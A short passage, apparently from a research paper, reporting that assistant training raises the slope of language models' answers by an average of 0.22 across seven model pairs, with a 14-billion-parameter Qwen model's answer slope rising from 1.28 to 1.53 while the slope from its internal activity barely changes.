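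Assistant training also raised the slope of the models' answers, by an average of 0.22 across seven pairs of models with and without it. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the slope of its answers rose from 1.28 to 1.53, while the slope from its internal activity rose only from 1.70 to 1.77. Assistant training can therefore strengthen the relationships in a model's answers with little change in what a regression can extract from its internal activity.
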